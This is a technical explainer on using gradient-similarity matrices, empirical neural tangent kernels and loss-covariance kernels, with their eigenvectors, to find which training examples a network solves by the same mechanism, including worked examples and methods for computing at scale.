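# Gradient-similarity matrices and their eigenvectors as maps of which training examples share a mechanism

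## Examples, gradients and mechanisms

A gradient-similarity matrix has one row and one column for every example in a collection. Each entry shows whether small changes to a trained neural network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that improve its answer on one example would also improve its answer on another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these matrices to try to work out which examples a network solves in the same way.

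The question is hard because nobody writes the network's procedure. People choose the data and the goal, and training finds values for millions or billions of parameters that work. Looking at outputs helps only a little, because a network may give the same output on two inputs for different reasons, as Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*.

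### Examples, losses and gradients

Many of the networks in this line of work are small language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. An *example* is a context and the token that follows it, such as "Once upon a" followed by "time". A page of text contains hundreds of examples, one for nearly every token. In experiments on arithmetic, an example is a sum and its result.

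The *loss* on an example measures how bad the model's prediction was. For language models, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside the network, which training changes in many small steps to lower the average loss.

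The *per-example gradient* is a vector with one entry for each weight. The entry is the rate at which the loss on that single example would rise if the weight went up slightly. Where a weight plays no part in the prediction, the entry is zero. Now suppose someone takes a small training step on example A alone, moving the weights a distance set by $\eta$ against A's gradient $g_A$. To a first approximation, the loss on another example B changes by

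$$-\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B,$$

where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. A positive inner product means that learning A helps with B, a negative one means that it hurts, and zero means that B doesn't notice either way. Charpiat and colleagues built their definition of similarity on this thought experiment, though with the network's output in place of its loss.

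Most of the language models discussed here are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. The *embedding* turns each token into a vector, and successive layers add to that vector. An *attention head* collects information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions it computes from their contents, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An *MLP layer* (or feedforward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. The *unembedding* converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. All four parts have weights, so all four can contribute entries to a gradient.

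### What counts as a mechanism

A *mechanism* is a part of a trained network's computation, carried by particular directions in its weights, that produces the right output on some set of examples. All the weights together form one long vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A direction in that space is a pattern of coordinated change across many weights, and it needn't line up with any one neuron, head or layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that this space is the natural place to look for mechanisms, since training stores everything the network learns in the weights.

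In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. Parts of the weights that are used together on many inputs may belong to one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues used this idea to split up a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, and the pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. This caveat matters for similarity matrices too, because they have eigenvectors whether or not the network has discrete mechanisms.

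Training examples can be alike without sharing a mechanism, most obviously when they have the same output. A comma may follow "Soon" because a phrase about time has opened the sentence, or follow "apples" because a list is under way. Examples with different outputs can also share a mechanism. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) clustered 10,000 predictions of a small language model by the similarity of their gradients. Most clusters contained a single predicted token, usually for one coherent reason, but one cluster contained cases of continuing a numbered sequence, where the right answer was a different number each time.

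Two examples with the same topic, or even the same task, may not share a mechanism either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They wrote variants of four standard tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and checked whether it worked on the others. One task was to read a list of objects and the boxes that hold them (a key in box D, a rose in box C) and then name the object in a given box. In one model with 7 billion weights, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant.

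That number slightly overstates the case. In 86 of the remaining pairs the transfer worked one way, as one would expect if one mechanism contained the other. Only 7 pairs failed in both directions. For the task of continuing a repeated sequence, every pair transferred both ways. So a shared task is decent evidence of a shared mechanism in some cases and poor evidence in others, and the wording of the task doesn't show which.

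Examples are usually compared by their *activations*, the intermediate values that a network computes as it processes an input, but this can be very misleading. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). It reported both correctly on inputs it had never seen. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the hard one for around 5%. Grouping inputs by their activations would reveal the easy feature and mostly miss the hard one, although the network computed both equally well. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) studied two-layer linear networks, which are mathematically tractable, and showed that activations can be similar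 when function is not, and vice versa. These mismatches are more limited in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, because such networks have to use activations specific to the task.

Charpiat and colleagues note that in a plain network, the gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the activation feeding into that weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's effect on the output. An activation with no effect downstream therefore drops out of the comparison, however large it is. This is the main reason to prefer gradients over activations, but it is far from proving that similar gradients mean a shared mechanism, partly because two different mechanisms may share weights.

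### Monogenic and polygenic examples

Michaud and colleagues call an example *monogenic* if the model's prediction on it depends on one mechanism and *polygenic* if it depends on more than one. The terms come from genetics, where one gene determines some traits and many genes jointly influence others.

"Once upon a", followed by "time", is a plausible monogenic example in a model that has read a lot of children's stories. Hardly anything else could come next, and one memorised phrase is enough to get it right. For a polygenic one, take "The Colosseum is in the country of". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, traced how a model of 2.8 billion weights handles prompts like this and found four mechanisms adding up:

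- some attention heads read the subject and promote facts about it, "Rome" and "Italy" alike, whatever the question was;
- others read "country of" and promote countries in general, with no regard to the Colosseum;
- a group of mixed heads does both;
- the MLP layers also promote countries.

"Italy" gets a push from each of them. Most of the mechanisms can't do the task alone, but the sum can.

Most examples are probably polygenic. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. On a few tokens it fell abruptly at one size, as one would expect if the model had gained a single missing mechanism, but on most it fell at several sizes. They had no repeat runs at each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise. Matena and Raffel (2025), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, also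 expect polygenic behaviour to be typical, because a context that could continue in more than one way will involve at least one factor for each continuation. Polygenic examples fit poorly into any method that puts each example in exactly one group.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 2$, is small enough to work through the whole approach by hand. Its prediction is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input. Training isn't finished, and every prediction is still 1 too high.

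| Example | Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | Right answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | 5 | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, 3) | 6 | 5 | (0, 3) |

Examples A and B depend only on the first weight, and C and D depend only on the second, so each weight is in effect a mechanism. A and D have the same prediction and the same right answer, even though they depend on different weights.

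Now take a training step on A alone, with $\eta = 0.1$. The first weight drops from 3 to 2.8. The loss on B falls from 0.5 to 0.32, while the losses on C and D stay exactly where they were. The inner products of the gradients contain this information for all the pairs at once:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

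The table splits into two blocks, one per mechanism, with zeros between them. The blocks are easy to see only because the examples are already grouped by mechanism. Nobody could spot them by eye in a table of thousands of examples in random order.

Eigenvectors avoid this problem. An eigenvector of a matrix $K$ is a list of numbers $v$, not all zero, that multiplication by $K$ only rescales: $Kv = \lambda v$, where the scale factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $K$ is a table of similarities between examples, $v$ has one number per example. Each example's number, multiplied by $\lambda$, equals the sum of all the examples' numbers, weighted by their similarity to it. When $\lambda$ is large, very similar examples therefore tend to get numbers of the same sign.

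In the table above, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 10, is (0, 0, 1, 3). It is zero on A and B and positive on C and D, so it picks out the examples that use the second weight. The next eigenvector, with eigenvalue 5, is (2, 1, 0, 0), and it picks out the examples that use the first weight. The other two eigenvalues are zero. Reordering the examples would reorder the entries of each eigenvector and change nothing else. Each leading eigenvector therefore gives every example a score, without anyone having to specify the mechanisms in advance, and these scores are a candidate answer to the original question of which examples share a mechanism.

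An eigenvector is only a candidate for a mechanism, as even this toy example shows. Dividing each gradient by its length turns the table's entries into cosines, so every entry in each block becomes 1 and both nonzero eigenvalues become 2. Because the eigenvalues are equal, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are as valid a pair of eigenvectors as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), but neither vector in the first pair isolates a mechanism. Real gradient matrices also depend on choices about which weights to count and how to scale the vectors.

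### Induction and grokking

Two phenomena come up repeatedly in the experiments. The first, *induction*, is continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same context. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that has learned induction will favour "sat on the mat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism, which uses two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". The second head, working at the later "cat", uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" initially have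 no information in common for attention to match on.

The rule works on any tokens, even random ones, so induction examples can share a mechanism without sharing a topic or output. That should make them a good test for a similarity matrix, though not an easy one. Michaud and colleagues removed such examples from their data, partly because they were so common and partly because their method had trouble grouping them together in early experiments.

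Induction heads also form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues found that they appeared during a short phase early in training, along with a visible bump in the loss curve, in language models of every size they examined, except those with only one layer.

*Grokking* is generalising long after memorising the training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of all possible division problems and answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The long delay is the defining feature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against using the word for every late improvement.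 *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats the reason for the long delay as an open question, then offers its own theory.

Grokking matters here because the network's answers on the training examples stay correct while its method changes from memorising to one that works on new problems. With arithmetic, the experimenter also knows which operation each example requires. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used this in *The Loss Kernel* to test their own measure of similarity, training one small transformer on both addition and division modulo 97.

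## Building the similarity matrix from gradients

The four-by-four table in the two-weight example came from multiplying gradients pair by pair. A real network needs the same calculation on a larger scale. Take $n$ examples and a network with $P$ weights, and stack the per-example gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$, which then has $n$ rows and $P$ columns. Multiplying $G$ by its transpose gives

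$$K = G G^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j.$$

In the two-weight model, the rows of $G$ are (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and $GG^\top$ is the earlier table.

A *kernel* is a similarity function on pairs of examples whose matrix of values has no negative eigenvalues. The inner product of loss gradients is a kernel because, for any vector $v$, $v^\top K v$ equals the squared length of $G^\top v$, which can't be negative. The eigenvalues of $K$ add up to the total squared length of the gradients, so each eigenvalue is the share of that total its eigenvector accounts for.

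### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so one can also compare examples by the gradients of the outputs. Just before the softmax, a language model has a score $f_c(x)$ for each of the $C$ tokens in its vocabulary. Each score has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients gives the Jacobian $J(x)$ of example $x$, a matrix with $C$ rows and $P$ columns. The *empirical neural tangent kernel* (eNTK) consists of the inner products of these rows:

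$$\Theta_{cc'}(x, x') = \sum_{\mu} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial w_\mu} \frac{\partial f_{c'}(x')}{\partial w_\mu}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = J(x) J(x')^\top.$$

For each pair of examples A and B, $\Theta(A, B)$ is a $C \times C$ block of numbers. If $\Theta_{cc'}(A, B)$ is positive, a small training step that raises the score of token $c'$ on B also raises the score of token $c$ on A.

The kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. In the wide limit, the kernel stays fixed and, together with the training data, determines the function the network learns. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed at a real network's actual weights, where the theory's guarantees mostly don't hold. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for interpretable features in this kernel's eigenvectors. It acknowledges that the trained networks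 it studies fall outside the theory, and presents the idea as a conjecture the theory suggested. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives some independent support for using the kernel after training, by fitting simple models on top of approximate eNTKs. The simple models' confidence in the right class consistently correlated with the original network's.

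The eNTK also has a practical advantage: it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, while a loss gradient does.

### Why well-predicted examples have short gradients

For the usual language-model loss, the two kernels are closely related. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the softmax gives to token $c$, and let $y$ be the right token, so that the loss is $-\log p_y$. Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

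$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y].$$

The right-hand side is the predicted probability minus 1 for the right token, and just the predicted probability for every other token. Call this list of $C$ numbers the error vector $e$. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is $g = J^\top e$, and so

$$g_A \cdot g_B = e_A^\top \, \Theta(A,B) \, e_B.$$

The loss-gradient kernel is therefore the eNTK weighted by the errors on both examples. Lin's review of the theory gives a similar formula, in which the change in a network's outputs after a training step is the eNTK multiplied by the derivatives of the loss.

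The error weighting has a large effect on the gradient's size. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the model gives the right one probability $p$. The error vector is $(-(1-p),\ 1-p)$, so the gradient is $1-p$ times a vector that doesn't involve the error (the gradient of the wrong token's score minus the gradient of the right token's score). The multiplier is 0.01 at $p = 99\%$ and 0.99 at $p = 1\%$.

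Suppose that 100 examples share one mechanism and the model gives the right token 99% probability on each of them. Another example depends on a different mechanism, and the model gives its right token only 1%. For simplicity, assume that the vectors being multiplied all have length 1, that the 100 examples have the same vector, and that the other example's vector is perpendicular to it. The 100 examples then produce an eigenvalue of $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$, and the other example produces an eigenvalue of $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. The leading eigenvector consists of the single example that the model got wrong, and its eigenvalue is 98 times that of the mechanism shared by the 100 examples it got right.

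Dividing each gradient by its length, so that the matrix contains cosines, fixes this, and the two eigenvalues become 100 and 1. Michaud and colleagues scaled their gradients this way before multiplying them. They also kept only examples with a loss below 0.1, where the model gives the correct answer a probability above about 90%. That filter alone wouldn't have been enough, because the multiplier can still be 0.09 for one such example and 0.001 for another.

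Others normalise for similar reasons. Matena and Raffel found that the examples with the largest norms are usually atypical, and without normalisation these would dominate their decomposition. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tests methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, scales gradients to unit length so that a few very long ones don't dominate the scores.

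Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) probably provide the best direct comparison of cosines and raw inner products, in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. For each test example, they found the most similar training example and checked whether it belonged to the class that the network had predicted. On average, it did 99.6% of the time when they used cosines of loss gradients and 70.1% of the time when they used raw inner products. A harder test is closer to the question of which examples share a mechanism. They merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained networks on the merged labels, and checked whether the nearest training example came from the same original class as the test example, even though the labels no longer showed that class. Cosines scored 75.3% and raw inner products 40.3%.

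On the same test, the cosine similarity of activations from all hidden layers scored 73.8%, almost as high as gradients. However, it failed a basic check that gradients passed, because its ranking of training examples changed too little when a randomly initialised network replaced the trained one.

Normalising also has drawbacks. It removes the size of the error vector but keeps its direction, so two examples with the same correct token can still look alike for that reason alone. It also gives an example that the model predicts with 99.99% confidence the same weight as one at 90%, even though the first example's gradient contains almost nothing but the small differences between improbable tokens.

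### Examples and weights as two sides of one matrix

Multiplying in the other order gives $G^\top G$, which has one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and they pair with the eigenvectors over examples.

To see why, take an eigenvector $u$ of $GG^\top$ with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let

$$w = G^\top u = \sum_i u_i \, g_i,$$

which is the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by that example's entry in $u$. Then $G^\top G\, w = G^\top (G G^\top u) = \lambda w$. So $w$ is an eigenvector of $G^\top G$ with the same eigenvalue. The argument also runs in reverse, which means that the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and there can be no more of them than the smaller of $n$ and $P$. In the two-weight model, the leading eigenvector (0, 0, 1, 3) has the partner $1 \cdot (0,1) + 3 \cdot (0,3) = (0, 10)$, which points along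 the second weight. The next one, (2, 1, 0, 0), has the partner (5, 0), along the first.

Since $g_i \cdot w = \lambda u_i$, a small move of the weights along the partner direction $w$ changes the loss on each example in proportion to that example's entry in $u$. The eigenvector $u$ therefore describes the pattern of rises and falls in loss that this move would cause. For the leading eigenvector, $w$ is the direction in which a small step of fixed length causes the largest total squared change in loss. That makes the leading eigenvector a reasonable place to look for a mechanism, though it may reflect more than one mechanism.

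With $w$, one can score examples from outside the original collection by taking the inner product of their gradients with $w$ and dividing by $\lambda$. One can also test an interpretation by moving the weights along $w$ and seeing which predictions change. Lin did not run such interventions for the eNTK, and lists their absence as a limitation.

The matrix $G^\top G$ divided by $n$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, which is often used to approximate the curvature of the loss. *Influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would change if the model had trained without a given example, multiply gradients by the inverse of the curvature. Inverting suppresses the leading directions, as Lin notes, so an influence score and a leading eigenvector can emphasise quite different parts of the same gradients.

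### Which layers to include

The inner product of two long vectors is the sum of the inner products of their pieces, so a gradient-similarity matrix is a sum of one matrix per layer. Each of these has a simple structure. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix, and let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. At a single position in the text, the gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product $b a^\top$, and

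$$g_A \cdot g_B = (a_A \cdot a_B)(b_A \cdot b_B).$$

For examples with several positions, the layer's contribution is the sum of these products over all pairs of positions. Lin derives the analogous factors of the eNTK for a one-layer transformer and shows that deeper transformers follow the same pattern. A layer contributes to the similarity of two examples only if their inputs to the layer overlap and the layer's output affects their predictions in related ways.

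The formula helps explain why some researchers leave out the first and last layers. In the unembedding, $b$ is the error vector $e$, so its contribution includes the factor $e_A \cdot e_B$, which tends to be large when two examples have the same right token. An embedding weight has a nonzero gradient only if its token occurs in the context, so two examples can overlap there only through tokens that their contexts share. Michaud and colleagues excluded both sets of weights because they are high-dimensional and may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They also excluded layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations between layers, because in toy experiments these weights seemed to contain less information about clusters. Matena and Raffel also left out embedding and layer-normalisation weights.

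Gradients also differ in scale between layers, and cosines don't remove this difference. Suppose two examples have identical gradients of length 1 in one layer and perpendicular gradients of length 10 in another. Their cosine is 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second, but $1/101$, or about 0.01, for both layers together. In the transformer that Lin trained on modular addition, which had no layer normalisation, the eigenvalues of different layers differed by orders of magnitude, and the layers with the largest eigenvalues dominated the total. Lin therefore analysed each layer separately, using the *layerwise* eNTK.

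*Select or Project?*, a master's thesis (Hinterleitner, 2025), points out that the cosines from separate layers don't add up to the cosine for the whole gradient. Inner products do add up, so if you store them for each layer, including each gradient's product with itself, you can later compute the cosine for any combination of layers without computing another gradient.

### Which outputs to compare

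The eNTK has a $C \times C$ block for every pair of examples, but an eigenvector with one score per example requires a single number for every pair. Several methods can produce that number, and each can use the gradients for all the weights or for only one layer.

| Version of the eNTK | What it compares | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Per-class | The gradient of one chosen token's score | $n \times n$ for each token |
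| Flattened | Every score with every other score | $nC \times nC$ |
| Trace | Each token's score with itself, summed over tokens | $n \times n$ |
| Pseudo | The gradient of the sum of all scores | $n \times n$ |

The per-class version suits problems with few possible answers, where one can look at each in turn or average the results. Engel and colleagues introduced the trace version in a cosine form, and it was their most consistent stand-in for the network. The pseudo version takes less compute and provably approximates the full kernel in wide networks with random initial weights, but that proof gives little assurance about trained networks. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the sum of the scores can change without affecting the predictions.

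The flattened version keeps all the information, but it can be enormous. Lin applied it to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. With 1,024 examples, the matrix would have about 268 million rows. But the scores are a linear function of the model's final hidden vector, which has only 640 entries, so Lin could use a suitably transformed matrix with $1{,}024 \times 640$ rows, about 655,000. This smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors convert exactly into those of the full matrix. Each eigenvector still assigns 640 numbers to every example. In practice, most of each eigenvector lay along one direction in that 640-dimensional space, so Lin used each example's coordinate along that direction as that example's score.

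Loss gradients require a different choice, between the loss on the true next token and the loss on the token the model considers most likely. Matena and Raffel use the predicted token for the simpler version of their method and for their gradient-clustering baseline, so neither needs labels. The two losses are the same whenever the model's top prediction is correct.

When the model is wrong, the gradients for the true and predicted answers can be almost opposite. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the second is the right one. The error vector is (0.90, −0.92, 0.02) for the true answer and (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) for the predicted answer, and the cosine between them is −0.98. The predicted token is better for studying how the model arrived at its output, while the true token is better for finding out which examples would help or hurt each other in further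 training. Either gradient covers only one answer, so Matena and Raffel's main method instead uses a per-example Fisher matrix, which covers all the answers the model considers possible.

### Memory and random projection

Storage is the main obstacle. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with 1.2 billion weights takes up about 4.7 GB, and a thousand take up 4.7 TB. The Jacobians for the eNTK are $C$ times larger. Lin calculates that 1,000 examples, 100 million weights and 100 possible answers would require 40 TB. The finished matrix is much smaller, at 400 MB for 10,000 examples, and one can build it in blocks without holding all of $G$ at once. Michaud and colleagues needed a few hours on one A100 GPU to compare 10,000 examples on a model with 19 million non-embedding weights.

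For larger models, the usual method is *random projection*, which replaces each gradient $g$ with the much shorter vector $Rg/\sqrt{k}$. Here $R$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $P$ columns, where $k$ is far smaller than $P$, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

It may seem odd that this preserves anything. But consider one row $r$ of the matrix. It turns the two gradients into the numbers $r \cdot g_A$ and $r \cdot g_B$, and their product is

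$$(r \cdot g_A)(r \cdot g_B) = \sum_{\mu,\nu} r_\mu r_\nu \, g_{A\mu} \, g_{B\nu}.$$

On average, $r_\mu r_\nu$ is 1 when $\mu = \nu$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of the whole sum is $g_A \cdot g_B$. One row gives a very noisy estimate, but the projection averages $k$ of them. For gradients of length 1, the typical error is between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1.4/\sqrt{k}$. Engel and colleagues used $k = 10{,}240$, which makes the error about 0.01 regardless of how many weights the model has. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a $k$ on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all the distances between $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*).

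Hu and colleagues also warn against relying on the lemma for influence functions, because preserving distances doesn't ensure that projection preserves a matrix inverse. Without further safeguards, the projection would need at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix, and in large models that rank is often close to the number of examples. A plain similarity matrix doesn't have this problem because it involves no inverse.

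Small errors in the entries can still add up to large errors in the eigenvalues. If 10,000 examples have perpendicular gradients of length 1, every eigenvalue of the true matrix is 1. After projection to 10,240 dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory implies that the eigenvalues spread from nearly 0 to nearly 4. An eigenvalue of 200 would be far above this noise, but an eigenvalue of 3 could come from noise alone.

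All the gradients must go through the same random matrix, or their inner products become meaningless. The software described in *dattri-LLM* (2026) therefore generates its projections from a fixed random seed for each layer. It can project either the flattened gradient or the two factors $a$ and $b$ separately, without first multiplying them together. *Bergson* (2026) describes another library, for models with billions of weights, that keeps gradients on disk for reuse and can split them by token and by attention head.

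After projection, the partner directions of the eigenvectors lie in the projected space and no longer correspond to weights. Matena and Raffel had this problem with their own components and recovered approximate weight-space directions with compressed sensing, which assumes that most entries are close to zero. Recovering an eigenvector's partner $w$ is easier because it is the gradient of a weighted sum of losses, $\sum_i u_i L_i$, which can be computed with one more pass through the examples, this time without projection.

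### Finding eigenvectors without the matrix

*Lanczos iteration* avoids both the projection and the matrix. It only requires multiplying $K$ by vectors $v$, which takes two steps because $Kv = G(G^\top v)$. The first step computes $G^\top v$, the gradient of the weighted sum of losses $\sum_i v_i L_i$, which ordinary backpropagation can do in batches. The second multiplies the result by $G$, which gives the rate at which each example's loss changes as the weights move in the direction $G^\top v$. Automatic differentiation can compute these rates without writing out any per-example gradient. The same method works for the eNTK, with $J$ in place of $G$.

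Repeatedly multiplying a list by the matrix increases the leading eigenvectors' share of it. If a random starting list contains equal parts of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 5, then after five multiplications the first part is $2^5 = 32$ times as large as the second. Lanczos iteration makes better use of the same multiplications by keeping the part of each new list that is perpendicular to the earlier ones, then solving a small eigenvector problem within the space that these lists span. Lin runs twice as many steps as eigenvectors wanted, so finding 25 takes 50 multiplications.

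The method avoids projection noise, but it yields only the leading eigenvectors, not a table of pairwise similarities. It also doesn't suit procedures that first transform each entry of that table, as Michaud and colleagues did when they converted cosines to angles before clustering.

### Selecting layers or projecting everything

Keeping the gradients of only a few layers takes less compute than either method. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, a paper that grew out of the thesis, compared this approach with random projection on a language model with 1.2 billion weights. They had another model paraphrase 988 prompts and responses from the fine-tuning data. They checked whether the gradient of each paraphrase had a higher cosine similarity with the gradient of its original than with the gradients of four similar-looking alternatives. In a harder variant,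 the model under study wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt.

The full gradient identified the original for 99.3% of paraphrases but only 21.8% of the model's own responses, where guessing would get 20%. Adding weight matrices one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, raised these figures to 99.8% and about 36%. For paraphrases, the best selection contained less than 5% of the weights. Random projection was no more accurate than the full gradient, but it reproduced the full gradient's similarity scores almost perfectly. Projecting the gradient down to 1% of its size gave a match of at least 0.999 for paraphrases.

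Some of selection's advantage may be overfitting, because the procedure chose matrices by their accuracy on the same examples used to evaluate it. The comparison of running times, about four hours for selection and more than 900 for projection, also puts projection at a disadvantage, because it used 12 million dimensions (1% of 1.2 billion), over a thousand times as many as Engel and colleagues used.

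More importantly, a method can recognise paraphrases without recognising mechanisms. On the paraphrases, gradients of the embedding alone matched the full gradient's 99.3%, and shared words could account for much of that. So these results are no reason to prefer the selected layers for a map of mechanisms. They do show that projection and selection have different purposes. Projection gives an approximation of the full matrix that takes less storage, including its flaws, while selecting layers changes what the matrix measures, for better or worse. For mechanisms, a sensible default is to choose layers by what they compute, then project their gradients if they are still too large to store.

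## Building the similarity matrix from loss covariance

A gradient describes the loss at only one setting of the weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland's alternative is to move the weights to thousands of nearby settings and record the loss on every example at each one. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the network probably relies on some of the same weights for both. The *loss kernel* of Adam and colleagues is the matrix of these covariances:

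$$K(A,B) = \mathrm{Cov}_w[\ell_A(w), \ell_B(w)] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[(\ell_A(w) - \bar\ell_A)(\ell_B(w) - \bar\ell_B)\big].$$

Here $\ell_A(w)$ is the loss on example A at weights $w$, and $\bar\ell_A$ is its average over all the settings. Each diagonal entry of $K$ is the variance of one example's loss. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so $K$ is a kernel in the sense used earlier.

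The normalised form is the correlation,

$$R(A,B) = \frac{K(A,B)}{\sqrt{K(A,A)\,K(B,B)}},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. (If either variance is zero, $R$ is zero by definition.) It plays the same role as the cosine does for gradients. Small perturbations tend to change the loss least on the examples that the model predicts well, just as those examples have the shortest gradients, and the correlation removes this difference.

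### The probe distribution

The kernel depends on how one perturbs the weights. Large random changes would simply break the network. Adam and colleagues draw the weights from a *probe distribution* that favours settings with low training loss close to the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-n\beta\, L(w)\big)\,\cdot\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $L(w)$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

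The factor with $L(w)$ makes a setting exponentially less likely as its training loss rises. In their image experiment, Adam and colleagues used $n\beta = 20$, so a rise of 0.05 in the average loss makes a setting about 2.7 times less likely, and a rise of 0.5 makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The factor therefore acts as a soft cutoff on training loss. It is much looser than in standard Bayesian inference, where $\beta$ is 1 and $n\beta$ would be the size of the training set, about 1.3 million images.

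The other factor is a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights. Without it, the sampler could move to a different solution that has equally low loss but uses other mechanisms. The number $\gamma$ is the *localisation strength*. With this pull alone, each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.1 for $\gamma = 100$ and about 0.016 for $\gamma = 4{,}000$.

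### Sampling the weights and estimating the kernel

Nobody can sample directly from such a distribution over millions of weights, so Adam and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise added at every step. The full procedure follows.

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples, compute the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{batch}}$ of their average loss, and update the weights:
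$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi,$$
where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Repeat step 2 for a burn-in period and discard those settings.
4. Continue for $T$ more steps. At each one, run the network on every example in the map and store the losses.
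5. Do the same in $C$ independent chains, which gives $S = CT$ losses for each example.
6. Subtract each example's mean loss from its $S$ losses. For every pair of examples, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up, and divide by $S - 1$. The result is the estimate of $K(A,B)$.
7. Divide by the two standard deviations to get $R(A,B)$.

The centred losses form a matrix $M$ with one row per example and one column for each of the $S$ draws, and the estimated kernel is $MM^\top/(S-1)$. This has the same structure as $GG^\top$, with draws in place of weights. The estimate can have at most $S-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. The ImageNet map used 15 chains of 500 draws for 10,000 images, so at most 7,499 of its 10,000 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

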